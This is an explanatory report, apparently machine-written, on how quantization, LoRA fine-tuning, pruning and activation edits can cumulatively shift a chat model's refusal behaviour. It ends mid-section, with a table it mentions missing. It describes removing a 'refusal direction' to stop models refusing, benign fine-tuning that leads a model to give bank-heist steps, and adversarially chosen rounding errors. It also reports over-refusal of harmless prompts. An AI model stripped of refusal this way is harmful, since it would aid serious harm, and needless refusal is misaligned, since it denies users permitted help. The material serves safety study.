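# How many tiny changes to a language model can add up to a shift in its behavior

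## Small changes to a trained model, and what they might do

A large language model produces text by doing arithmetic with its weights, which are usually billions of numbers set during training. After training, the developer tests the model's ability and safety, including whether it refuses requests for help with serious harm. Many people then use a slightly altered copy of the model. Someone may have rounded the weights so that the file fits on a laptop, trained the model a little further on a company's documents, or set some of the weights to zero to save computation.

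Most of these changes alter each weight only slightly, producing millions of tiny errors in both directions. If the errors cancel out, the developer's safety test results still apply to the copy. If they add up, the copy may refuse more or less often than the original, or stop correcting stereotypes that the original would correct.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, writes that chat models on phones and laptops are mostly 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. Such a copy takes up about a quarter of the space and is nearly as capable as the original, and people usually check only its capability. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, similarly complains that people rely on the original model's evaluation for the compressed copy and rarely repeat the tests. A particular altered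 copy, such as the 4-bit version that a given tool makes, is called a *build*.

Rounded ("quantized") and repackaged models are common. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most downloaded models of all types, including image generators, quantized models made up 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Hugging Face (2026) concludes that such intermediaries now steer a meaningful part of what typical users can run. Further training is also popular. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that the site has hundreds of thousands of small fine-tuning add-ons. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since they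 miss private deployments and copies from other sites.

### From weights to words

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, perhaps 4,096 of them in a mid-sized model. Each list then passes through a few dozen layers. Each layer multiplies the list by matrices of weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back to the list, which researchers call the residual stream. All these intermediate numbers are called *activations*. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next.

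After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final list into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The model picks the next token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Many safety tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

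A small change in the logit of one token can change a model's whole reply. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for instructions on robbing a bank. It answered "I can't fulfill that request." After brief further training on ordinary instructions and answers, its reply began "1. Plan the heist". The two replies differ from the first token. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the logit for "I" is 5.0, the logit for "1" is 4.6, and all the others are much lower. The probabilities are then about 60% and 40%, and greedy decoding picks "I". If the logit for "1" rises by 0.5, the model opens with "1" instead, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that opening.

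### Four ways to change a model

A *perturbation* is any change to a model's weights or activations, whether intended or a side effect. Four kinds matter most in practice.

*Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits. Full-precision chat models typically use 16 bits per weight; four bits leave room for only sixteen different values. The tool lays out a grid of allowed values and moves each weight to a nearby one, in the simplest method the nearest. The distance between neighboring values is the quantization step. With a step of 0.02 and a grid running from −0.16 to 0.14, three weights might fare like this:

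| Original weight | Rounded weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 0.14 | +0.003 |
| −0.052 | −0.06 | −0.008 |
| 0.081 | 0.08 | −0.001 |

The rounding error is the rounded weight minus the original. If a weight lies within the grid's range, rounding it to the nearest value moves it by at most half a step, which is 0.01 here.

Real tools fit a separate grid to each small group of weights. In the default format that Kaya tested, 64 weights share one grid, and storing the description of each grid brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Other tools, such as AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model and use the results to choose the rounded values. The same model at the same number of bits can therefore have quite different rounding errors. The number of bits in a build's name can also be inaccurate. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured the files of two large open models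 and found that the "3-bit" builds stored 4.31 and 4.01 bits per weight, because the tools keep some parts of a model at higher precision.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new examples. The common method that needs the fewest computing resources is the *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. Training changes only B and A. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

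For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 has a B that is 4,096 by 16 and an A that is 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. The trainer has fewer numbers to learn and store, but the product BA is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it to W₀ will generally alter every weight. Users often add it permanently, since the merged model runs exactly as fast as the original.

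*Pruning* sets some weights to zero, often those already closest to it. Of the three example weights, −0.052 is the closest to zero. Pruning it changes it over six times as much as rounding did and leaves the other two unchanged. Pruning makes larger changes than quantization but to fewer weights, since quantization slightly changes nearly all of them.

*Activation edits* change a model's activations while it runs and leave its weights alone. An edit can add a chosen vector to the residual stream, or remove the part of the stream that lies along that vector. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses both operations. To remove the part of the activations x that lies along a vector r̂ of length one, it replaces x with x − r̂(r̂ᵀx). The paper also shows that the removal can be built into the weights by making the same subtraction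 in every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The change to each matrix has rank one, which is lower than the rank of almost any adapter.

### Refusal rates and the refusal direction

To measure refusal, researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and label each reply. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests the model declines, and the *harmful compliance rate* is the share it helps with. The two need not add up to 100%, because some replies are neither refusals nor compliance. Cao and colleagues, for example, also label deflections (a lecture, or a safe alternative to what the user wanted) and incoherent text. If a model is so damaged that it writes gibberish, its refusal rate will fall without a rise in its harmful compliance rate.

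The labeling method also matters. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is quick, but it miscounts replies that apologize and then help anyway, so they also used a safety classifier to judge whether each reply was harmful. Cao and colleagues had two language models judge whether each full reply complied. For the LoRA models, the two judges agreed in 98.7% of cases.

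A model can also refuse too much. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama 2, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without a test like this, a version of a model that has started refusing more prompts of every kind could be mistaken for a safer one.

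Comparing a build with its original takes two numbers. *Churn* is the share of prompts whose outcome changed, and *net shift* is the change in the compliance rate. Suppose the original complies with 100 of 500 harmful requests. If the build complies with 20 that the original refused and refuses 20 that the original answered, churn is 8% and the net shift is zero. If instead 30 prompts change toward compliance and 10 toward refusal, churn is still 8%, but the net shift is +4 percentage points. If each of the 40 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 would occur about twice in a thousand tries. A net shift too large to be explained by evenly balanced churn is a *directional shift*.

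A model's responses to thousands of unrelated prompts may shift together because of the *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the formatting tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate vector. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when they removed it and on when they added it, with little other change in behavior.

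Removing this single direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. A change to the weights that pushed activations along such a direction could therefore alter refusal on many prompts at once, while a larger change that pushed them elsewhere might not affect refusal.

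Later work gives reason not to assume that a model has exactly one refusal direction, meaning a direction that affects refusal when somebody edits it. *Minionese* (2026) reviews studies in which families of directions could control refusal, and in which a model's representation of harmfulness was separate from the direction that produces the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

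### Three meanings of "directional"

A claim that quantization or fine-tuning has a directional effect on safety could be about a build, a model or a technique. Evidence for a claim about one does not carry over to the others.

Running a quantized build and the original model on the same prompts is enough to show whether that build has a net shift in behavior, and some shifts are very large. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six small models across many quantized formats. According to the study's main judge, AWQ builds changed refusal rates by as much as 57 points, while 8-bit builds never changed them by more than 2.6. These results are solid for the builds tested, but another tool's build of the same model will have different rounding errors and may behave differently.

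A model has what Kaya calls a lean if most perturbations of a given size would push it the same way. The cause would then lie in the model. For example, so many of its refusals may be near the tipping point that almost any disturbance weakens them. Testing one build cannot establish a lean, because its error is only one of many possible errors of that size. Establishing one requires constructing many artificial errors of the same size and testing those too. So far there is little evidence for a lean under 4-bit rounding. In the two small models where Kaya made the comparison, the effects of random errors averaged close to zero, while the effect of the real rounding error did not.

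The claim that a technique shifts behavior means that it pushes most models the same way, so showing this requires testing a range of models. The evidence is stronger for fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless training data, and compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points in 84 of them. The effect depended heavily on the data. It appeared in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models that were trained on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, but GSM8K, a set of school math problems, produced it in only one of those models. The claim therefore looks well supported for LoRA training on general instructions, but poorly supported for LoRA training in general. The results also don't imply that small changes tend to push behavior one way, because the training data determine the direction in which the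 weights move, and random changes of the same size could still cancel out.

The evidence on quantization is mixed. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) claims a general effect in its title, but its text notes that earlier studies disagreed and that a total bias score can hide opposite changes in individual answers. Kaya found that 4-bit quantization shifted two models in opposite directions. The degree of compression seems to matter a good deal. Ferrara asked models to continue articles that opened on a stereotype, and counted how often they challenged it, corrected it or declined to continue. Builds that stored at least 4.0 bits per weight did this about as often as the originals, within 5 points. All four builds at 2.8 bits or below did it less often, by 25 to 54 points. However, those four came from only two model families, and one was a model retrained to work at one bit. In two of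 the others, much of the drop came from answers that only repeated the prompt, which is closer to a breakdown than to a change of values.

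## How tiny errors cancel or add up

A 4-bit version of a model with eight billion weights contains nearly eight billion rounding errors. No single error matters, but together they can shift the model's scores enough to change a reply. A standard approximation from calculus splits their combined effect on the scores into a part that reverses when every error changes sign and a part that doesn't.

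### The two terms

Let f(w) be a *behavior score*, a number that depends on the model's weights w and on the prompt. One useful score is the logit of a token that opens a refusal minus the logit of a token that opens an answer. When this score is positive, the model is more likely to produce the refusal token than the answer token. A perturbation adds an error to each of the n weights. If e is the list of these errors, the altered model has weights w + e.

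We can phase the error in gradually by using weights w + te, with t rising from 0 to 1. The score is then a function of t alone, and its Taylor expansion around t = 0 has a term in t, a term in t², and higher-order terms that are negligible if the error is small enough.

The term in t depends on the *gradient* g. Its entry gᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when only weight i moves, so all the errors together contribute g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ, or g·e for short. The term in t² depends on the *Hessian* H, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which gᵢ itself changes as weight j moves, so H describes how the score curves. Setting t = 1 gives

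change in score ≈ g·e + ½ eᵀHe

where eᵀHe is the sum of eᵢHᵢⱼeⱼ over all pairs of weights, including each weight paired with itself.

Reversing every error turns e into −e, the *mirror error*. This changes the sign of the first term but not the second, because each product eᵢeⱼ contains two minus signs. Testing both the real error and the mirror error therefore separates the terms. If the real error changes the score by −0.5 and the mirror error changes it by +0.3, the first term is −0.4 and the second is −0.1, ignoring higher terms. When Kaya tried the mirror error on two chat models, the estimated shift in behavior changed sign, as it should if the first term dominates.

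The second term stays the same if every error flips sign, but it depends on which errors share a sign. *Up or Down?* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2020) writes out this expansion for rounding and gives an example with two weights, in which H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Then eᵀHe = e₁² + e₂² + e₁e₂. Two errors of size 0.01 give 0.0003 if they have the same sign and 0.0001 if they have opposite signs. Rounding each weight to its nearest value keeps every error small but doesn't account for how the errors combine, so it isn't always the best choice.

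### Adding a billion contributions

Consider the first term alone. Weight i contributes gᵢeᵢ to the change in score. Suppose that a model has n = 10⁹ weights and that each contributes 10⁻⁷ logits, some upward and some downward. The total depends almost entirely on how the signs are related:

| Relation between the contributions | Typical size of the total, in logits |
|---|---|
| Independent, either sign equally likely | 0.003 |
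| Average pairwise correlation of 10⁻⁵ | 0.32 |
| All the same sign | 100 |

Independent contributions mostly cancel, and what remains grows with the square root of n: √10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ is about 0.003. If all of them agree, the total grows with n itself: 10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100. The middle row comes from the formula for the variance of a sum. If each contribution has size c and mean zero, and the average correlation between two of them is ρ, then

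variance of the total = nc² [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here (n − 1)ρ is about 10,000, so the variance is about 10,000 times what it would be if the changes were independent, and the typical total is 100 times larger. A correlation of 10⁻⁵ would be very hard to notice between any two weights, but its effect adds up because a billion weights form about half a billion billion pairs. In the invented bank-robbery example, a gap of 0.4 logits separated refusing from answering. A change of 0.003 would almost never close a gap of that size, while a change of 0.32 would close many gaps that are slightly smaller.

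Correlation determines the size of the total but not its sign. The correlation here is taken over many errors that could have arisen, for instance from different rounding grids. If the contributions have mean zero, some grids would give a total of about +0.32 logits and others about −0.32. The total tends toward one sign only if the contributions lean that way on average, though the lean can be slight. If 50.16% of them were positive and 49.84% negative, the total would average +0.32 logits.

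Numerical analysts have long dealt with the same contrast between n and √n. A computer that adds up n products rounds at every step, with a relative error of at most u each time. Shi (2026) explains in *Beyond atol and rtol* that the classical worst-case bound on the total error grows roughly as nu, whereas a bound that treats the errors as random with mean zero grows as √n·u. For 4,096 products in 32-bit arithmetic, nu is about 0.00024 and √n·u is about 0.000004. According to *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), the √n version was a rule of thumb for decades until Higham and Mary made it rigorous by modeling the rounding errors as independent with mean zero. The paper calls this assumption "useful (if not always realistic)".

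Shi notes that the assumption fails, for example, when an array contains the same value many times, because the rounding error repeats too. More generally, ordinary rounding is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same error. Calling the errors random only means that they have no relevant pattern.

Nagel and colleagues showed how much the pattern of rounding errors can matter. They rounded only the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, to 4 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gave an accuracy of 52.29%. Rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero, averaged 52.06% over 100 attempts. Rounding every weight up gave 0.10%, as did rounding every weight down, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 image categories. In all these versions, no weight within the grid's range moved by more than one quantization step.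 If the weights are spread evenly between grid values, the one-sided errors are only about 1.4 times as large as the random ones (by root mean square), so their size is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

### The same errors on every prompt

A build carries the same errors into every conversation, so their effects on different prompts can be correlated even when the errors in different weights are independent. Each prompt has its own gradient, but if thousands of harmful requests depend on the same refusal direction, their gradients probably have a good deal in common. The product g·e could then have the same sign on most of them, which would produce a common shift in one direction, though a small one if the errors are random.

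This can happen in a single layer. If the rounding errors in the layer's matrix are E and its input for some token is x, then its output is off by Ex. Averaged over many tokens, the output is off by E times the average input, which is zero only in special cases. *D²Quant* (2026) measured such an effect in language models. Quantizing the attention part of a layer shifted the activations that followed in a consistent direction across tokens, and the method adds a fixed correction to those activations to compensate. Averaging over more text will not make such a shift vanish. The shift need not affect refusal, however, and the paper was concerned with accuracy.

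Errors in trained models also cancel more than they would by chance. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, and a copy with random, untrained weights to a 4-bit format. The relative rounding errors were nearly identical in the two models, but by the last layer the error in the activations was 5.5 times larger in the untrained copy.

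The reason is how each layer's new error combines with the one it inherits. The squared size of the combined error is the sum of their squared sizes plus twice their dot product. Independent errors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero, as it was in the untrained copy. In the trained model, the dot product was usually negative, and over the first 48 layers it canceled about half of the growth that the new errors would otherwise have caused. When Chen and colleagues forced the new errors to be at right angles to the inherited ones in layers 17 to 48, the final relative error grew 2.94-fold. When they reversed the new errors that opposed the inherited ones, it grew 8.41-fold.

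In the variance formula, this corresponds to a negative ρ, which makes the total smaller than it would be if the errors were independent. This partial cancellation helps explain why 4-bit models remain so capable. The experiment measured the overall size of the error, but the error's effect on refusal also depends on its direction.

### Errors that line up with the gradient

The most direct way to get a one-sided change is for e to point along g or against it. The argument that many tiny aligned changes add up to a large one is best known from work on image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) asked why a change too small to see could make a classifier mistake one object for another.

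A linear model scores an image by taking the dot product w·x of its weights and the pixel values. Adding a disturbance η to the image changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the disturbance that raises the score most adds ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each pixel with a negative weight. The score then rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute value of the weights. More pixels therefore allow a larger change in the score, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Random disturbances of the same size typically change the score by an amount that grows only with √n. For a 784-pixel image and weights of equal size, the most effective disturbance changes the score 28 times as much as a typical random one.

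Real classifiers are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up. They changed each pixel's value by ε in the direction that increased the classifier's error. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, a neural network called a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Training on such images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The researchers' explanation is that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it rarely lines up with the direction that increases error.

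*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changed along straight lines from an image and found more nonlinearity in the adversarial direction than in random ones. This contradicts the earlier claim that the network is linear around the image. Small aligned changes can still add up, but how well this describes any particular network has to be measured.

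The same arithmetic applies when the weights change and the input stays fixed, with g in place of w and e in place of η. An attacker could produce the worst case by choosing rounding errors whose signs match those of g. Ordinary rounding doesn't select errors this way, so a limit on each weight's error allows the worst case but doesn't make it likely. Fine-tuning, by contrast, moves the weights against the gradient of the training loss at each step. If that gradient has a nonzero dot product with g, the behavior score changes too, and further steps may push it the same way, although g itself changes as the weights move. Rounding the fine-tuned weights can undo part of this shift, because updates much smaller than a quantization step may disappear.

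### A training failure caused by one-sided rounding

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traces an unusually complete example of aligned rounding errors. For more than two years, people training GPT-2, a small language model, had reported that the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, could suddenly explode after several thousand steps. This happened when they combined Flash Attention, a memory-saving way of computing attention, with BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only seven bits of a number's fraction.

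Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. It gives each earlier token a score, turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1, and uses them to take a weighted sum of lists of numbers called values. Qiu and Yao found that the failure developed as follows:

1. To avoid very large numbers, the program subtracts the highest score from all the scores before exponentiating them. The token with the highest score gets an attention weight of exactly 1, before a later step rescales the result. If two tokens tie, both get exactly 1.
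2. In some positions of the value lists, nearly all the numbers were negative. Multiplying by 1 leaves such a number unchanged, and adding two of them often gives a result that needs one more bit than BF16 has room for. Small leftovers from other terms tip the rounding away from zero. In one worked example, a sum of −4.70399 becomes −4.71875. The attention output is therefore too negative, time after time.
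3. The training program multiplies this output by its gradient and adds up the products to get one number per token, called δ. In the affected positions the gradient was negative too. A negative error times a negative gradient is positive, so δ came out too large.
4. The error in δ carries over to the gradient for the query weights, a matrix that helps to compute the attention scores. Each token adds its own δ error multiplied by a matrix of rank one. These matrices turned out to be very similar across tokens and training steps. If R is their common pattern, the total error is roughly R times the sum of the δ errors.
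5. Had the δ errors been evenly split between positive and negative, that sum would have stayed small. Over the 100 steps that Qiu and Yao tracked before the failure, it was consistently positive. Each update pushed the query weights a little further along R, until the weights and activations grew abnormally large and the loss exploded.

The errors added up because the coefficients had the same sign and the matrices they multiplied pointed in the same direction. With mixed signs or unrelated matrices, the errors would largely have canceled.

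The experiments support this chain well. Using Flash Attention only in the second layer was enough to cause the failure, and replacing it only there prevented it. Computing just the weighted sum of values in 32-bit arithmetic also prevented it. In the most telling test, Qiu and Yao kept the arithmetic in BF16 but changed the subtraction in the first step so that tied tokens got weights slightly or substantially below 1. This change makes no difference in exact arithmetic because the later rescaling undoes it. The program still rounded its results, but the errors no longer favored one sign, and training remained stable for 600,000 steps. They explain that subtracting a small fixed constant instead would not work because it would create a new one-sided error.

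This case involves one small model during training, where each update builds on the last. A finished model is rounded only once, so it doesn't have this feedback. Qiu and Yao found tied attention scores and similar rank-one matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, but they do not claim that training it in BF16 would fail.

### More weak refusals than weak compliances

Errors that raise scores as often as they lower them can still change how often a model complies with harmful requests. Suppose that a tester sends a model 1,000 harmful prompts. Forty of the refusals and ten of the compliant replies have margins so small that a slight change in score would flip them, while the other replies are secure. If a perturbation flips a quarter of each group on average, 10 refusals become compliance and 2.5 compliant replies become refusals. Harmful compliance therefore rises by 7.5 prompts, or 0.75 percentage points,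 because more refusals than compliant replies had small margins.

This calculation assumes that each prompt's score moves independently. If a build's errors push all the scores the same way, individual builds will differ more from one another. Suppose the push flips half of the weak decisions it works against. A push toward compliance flips 20 refusals and raises harmful compliance by 2 points. A push toward refusal flips 5 compliant replies and lowers it by 0.5 points. If the two are equally likely, the average over many builds is still +0.75 points, but any single build will show a change of either +2 or -0.5.

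An earlier comparison of 4-bit error with random noise, cited by Kaya, gives some support to part of this picture. The refusals that broke were the original model's weakest. Whether a model has more weak refusals than weak compliances depends on the model and the prompts. A test set full of borderline jailbreaks could have the opposite imbalance from a list of blunt requests.

### Curvature at a trained optimum

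The second term, ½ eᵀHe, can also give random errors a one-sided effect. Suppose the score is now the loss and training has brought it to a minimum, so the gradient is zero. Since no small movement can reduce the loss, eᵀHe cannot be negative, whatever the signs of the errors. If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the products of different errors average to zero and each squared error averages σ², so the loss rises on average by ½σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H.

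In *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both terms while rounding Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits. They first rounded each of its 16 layers separately. According to the first term, the loss should have fallen in eight of these cases, but it rose in all 16. They then moved the weights of all the layers together, but only part of the way toward their rounded values. The last column of the table below is the actual rise in loss minus the first term.

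| Share of the rounding error applied | First term | Actual rise in loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000089 | 0.0000181 | 0.0000092 |
| 5% | 0.000045 | 0.000273 | 0.000228 |
| 10% | 0.000089 | 0.00100 | 0.00091 |
| 100% | 0.00089 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

Making the error ten times larger multiplies the first term by 10 and the remainder by about 100, as expected if the remainder comes from curvature. The two are about equal at 1% of the rounding error, but at the full error the remainder is more than 100 times as large as the first term.

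Hu and colleagues conclude instead that a second-order expansion is valid only very close to the original weights, because their own estimate of the second term was slightly negative and more than a thousand times too small. But the figures in the table suggest that the estimate was wrong. The remainder follows the square of the error closely all the way to full rounding, and the paper's formula for the Hessian has a minus sign that prevents the second term from being positive.

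Papers differ on whether a tool that tries to limit the rise in loss can ignore the first term. *First-Order Error Matters* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that GPTQ can't, because it rounds a matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate. These adjustments move the remaining columns away from their trained values, so the gradient may no longer be near zero. Adding a correction for this raised the score of a 3-bit Llama3-70B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 51.7% to 74.9%, compared with 78.6% for the original model. *C-PTQ* (2026), which deals mainly with models that handle both images and text, found negligible benefit in keeping the first term. The two results may be compatible, because a gradient that is negligible at the trained weights can become important once a tool has moved them.

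The effect of curvature on refusal is less clear. Training drives the gradient of the *average* loss toward zero, but not necessarily the gradient of the difference between two logits on one prompt. The gradient term can therefore dominate the change in a refusal score even when the curvature term dominates the change in the loss. Curvature would weaken refusal if safety training had brought refusal close to its own optimum, where any change to the weights would make it worse.

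Lopsided margins and curvature would each make a model tend to shift in one direction, so the mirror error would tend to shift its behavior the same way as the real error. In the two models that shifted in Kaya's study, the mirror error shifted behavior the opposite way, and the random errors showed no tendency toward either direction. For those models, at that error size, the evidence favors the first term.

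### How well the linear part predicts changed tokens

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues tested the first-order approximation directly on a language model in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). They were studying why adding random noise to a model's weights can produce variants that do better on reasoning tasks, and they suspected that the noise acts mainly by shifting the logits.

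They tested 32 random perturbations of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion parameters, at each of several noise levels. The prompts came from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For a clean comparison, they fixed the text in advance as each prompt followed by the original model's own reply, and recorded the most likely next token at every position. They then predicted these tokens for each perturbation using only the first-order term. The table shows how often the prediction was right at positions where the noise had changed the most likely token.

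| Standard deviation of the noise in each weight | Changed tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At a perturbation level of 0.001, the level used in the paper's main experiments, the linear term accounts for nearly nine in ten changed tokens, but at six times that level it accounts for only a quarter. The linear approximation therefore works well for small perturbations and fails gradually as they grow.

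These percentages cover only the positions where the token changed, so they do not measure how often the linear term predicts a change that never happens. The test also held the text fixed, so one changed token could not alter the rest of the reply. It used random noise and arithmetic puzzles, so it is indirect evidence about rounding and refusal.

The noise levels can still be compared roughly with rounding error. If weights are spread evenly between grid values, rounding to the nearest one gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 quantization steps. A noise level of 0.001 therefore corresponds to a step of about 0.0035, and 0.006 to about 0.02. Two builds with the same number of bits can differ in step size, because a group of weights with a wider range needs a coarser grid. The linear term could therefore approximate the effect of rounding well in one build and poorly in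 the other.

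## What rounding does to single decisions

Rounding a model's weights can change many of its answers while leaving its test score almost the same. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) applied six quantization methods to Llama 2 and Yi chat models and compared each quantized model with its 16-bit original on seven standard tests. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper calls these changes *flips*. This report uses the term more broadly, for any decision, usually the most likely next token, that differs between the original and the altered model. This definition also counts one wrong answer replacing another, which would raise the totals by 20 to 40%.

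Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, which is surprising. There are more right answers than wrong ones to disturb, and when a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, only one of the three other options is right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the *margin*, which they measure as the probability of the most likely option minus that of the second most likely. A smaller margin makes an answer easier to change, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. On MMLU, the margin of Llama 2 70B averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Consistent with this, one 4-bit build changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

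Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. The rounded build gets 30 of those wrong and changes its answer on 53 of the other 400. If a third of those 53 changes are to the right option, the build gains about 18 right answers, and its score falls by only 1.2 points even though 83 answers have changed. The real share is usually above a third because the remaining options are not equally likely, so the gains come closer to offsetting the losses.

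Dutta and colleagues saw a similar balance in running text. The log-probabilities that a quantized model gave each token looked like the original's with symmetric noise added, so their average barely moved. They call the noise a good analogy but are not sure it is accurate. Despite this cancellation, versions with many flips did markedly worse on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation that GPT-4 graded.

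### A noise model for one decision

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, put the noise idea into a formula and tested it on reward models. A reward model gives each candidate reply a score, and developers use it to train chat models or to pick the best of several replies. If m is the difference between two replies' scores, quantization changes it to m + ε. Shewale and colleagues treat ε as a draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The preference flips only if ε has the opposite sign to m and is larger, so

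P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A tie flips half the time. With a margin of one σ the probability is 16%, with two it is 2.3%, and with three it is about 0.1%.

Shewale and colleagues estimated σ from the two models' scores, without looking at the flips. In all 30 combinations of a reward model and a 4-bit quantizer, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had margins below two σ. The formula also accounts for the greater stability of large models. In one family, the share of decisions with margins below two σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. But the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 cases, typically by 20 to 45%, and the researchers could not say why.

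Other kinds of model show a similar pattern. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Quantization flipped 47% of LLaDA's decisions with margins below 0.1 and 51% of Dream's, close to the 50% that zero-mean noise predicts. In one of the models tested in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the questions on which the original was less than 70% confident made up 16.3% of the set but about 90% of the flips at 4 bits. Quantization can also flip confident decisions. Another 4-bit build changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original was at least 90% confident.

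The formula fails for some models that judge replies by writing "A" or "B". For Qwen2.5-3B with simple 4-bit rounding, it predicted that 23.6% of judgments would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of the flipped judgments had margins of three to five σ, where almost no flips would occur if the errors followed a bell curve. The formula also does not account for a shift shared by all the comparisons, because it assumes the average error is zero and σ measures only the spread around the average.

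Even without any such push, noise can change accuracy. Across six models and four quantizers, all 24 builds made more preferences wrong than they corrected. The split was nearly even in one 4-bit build of a Llama-based reward model, which changed 119 of 2,985 preferences, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. The smallest model, in the same 4-bit format, had 133 changes for the worse and 71 for the better. It started with about 2,613 right preferences and 372 wrong ones, so only 5% of the right ones flipped, compared with 19% of the wrong ones. Accuracy fell because there were many more right preferences to flip, just as compliance would rise if a model had more weak refusals than weak compliances.

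### Measuring how far a model has moved

Published comparisons of builds seldom count flips. They usually give a distance between the two models' next-token probabilities. If the original gives token i the probability pᵢ and the altered model gives it qᵢ, the two common distances are the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* and the *total variation*:

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation is the amount of probability that must move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of each token's original probability to its new one, weighted by the original probability. Researchers compute either measure at every position in a text and average the results.

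The invented bank-robbery example shows how differently the two grow. The refusal token led by 0.4 logits, and the table shows that lead shrinking step by step.

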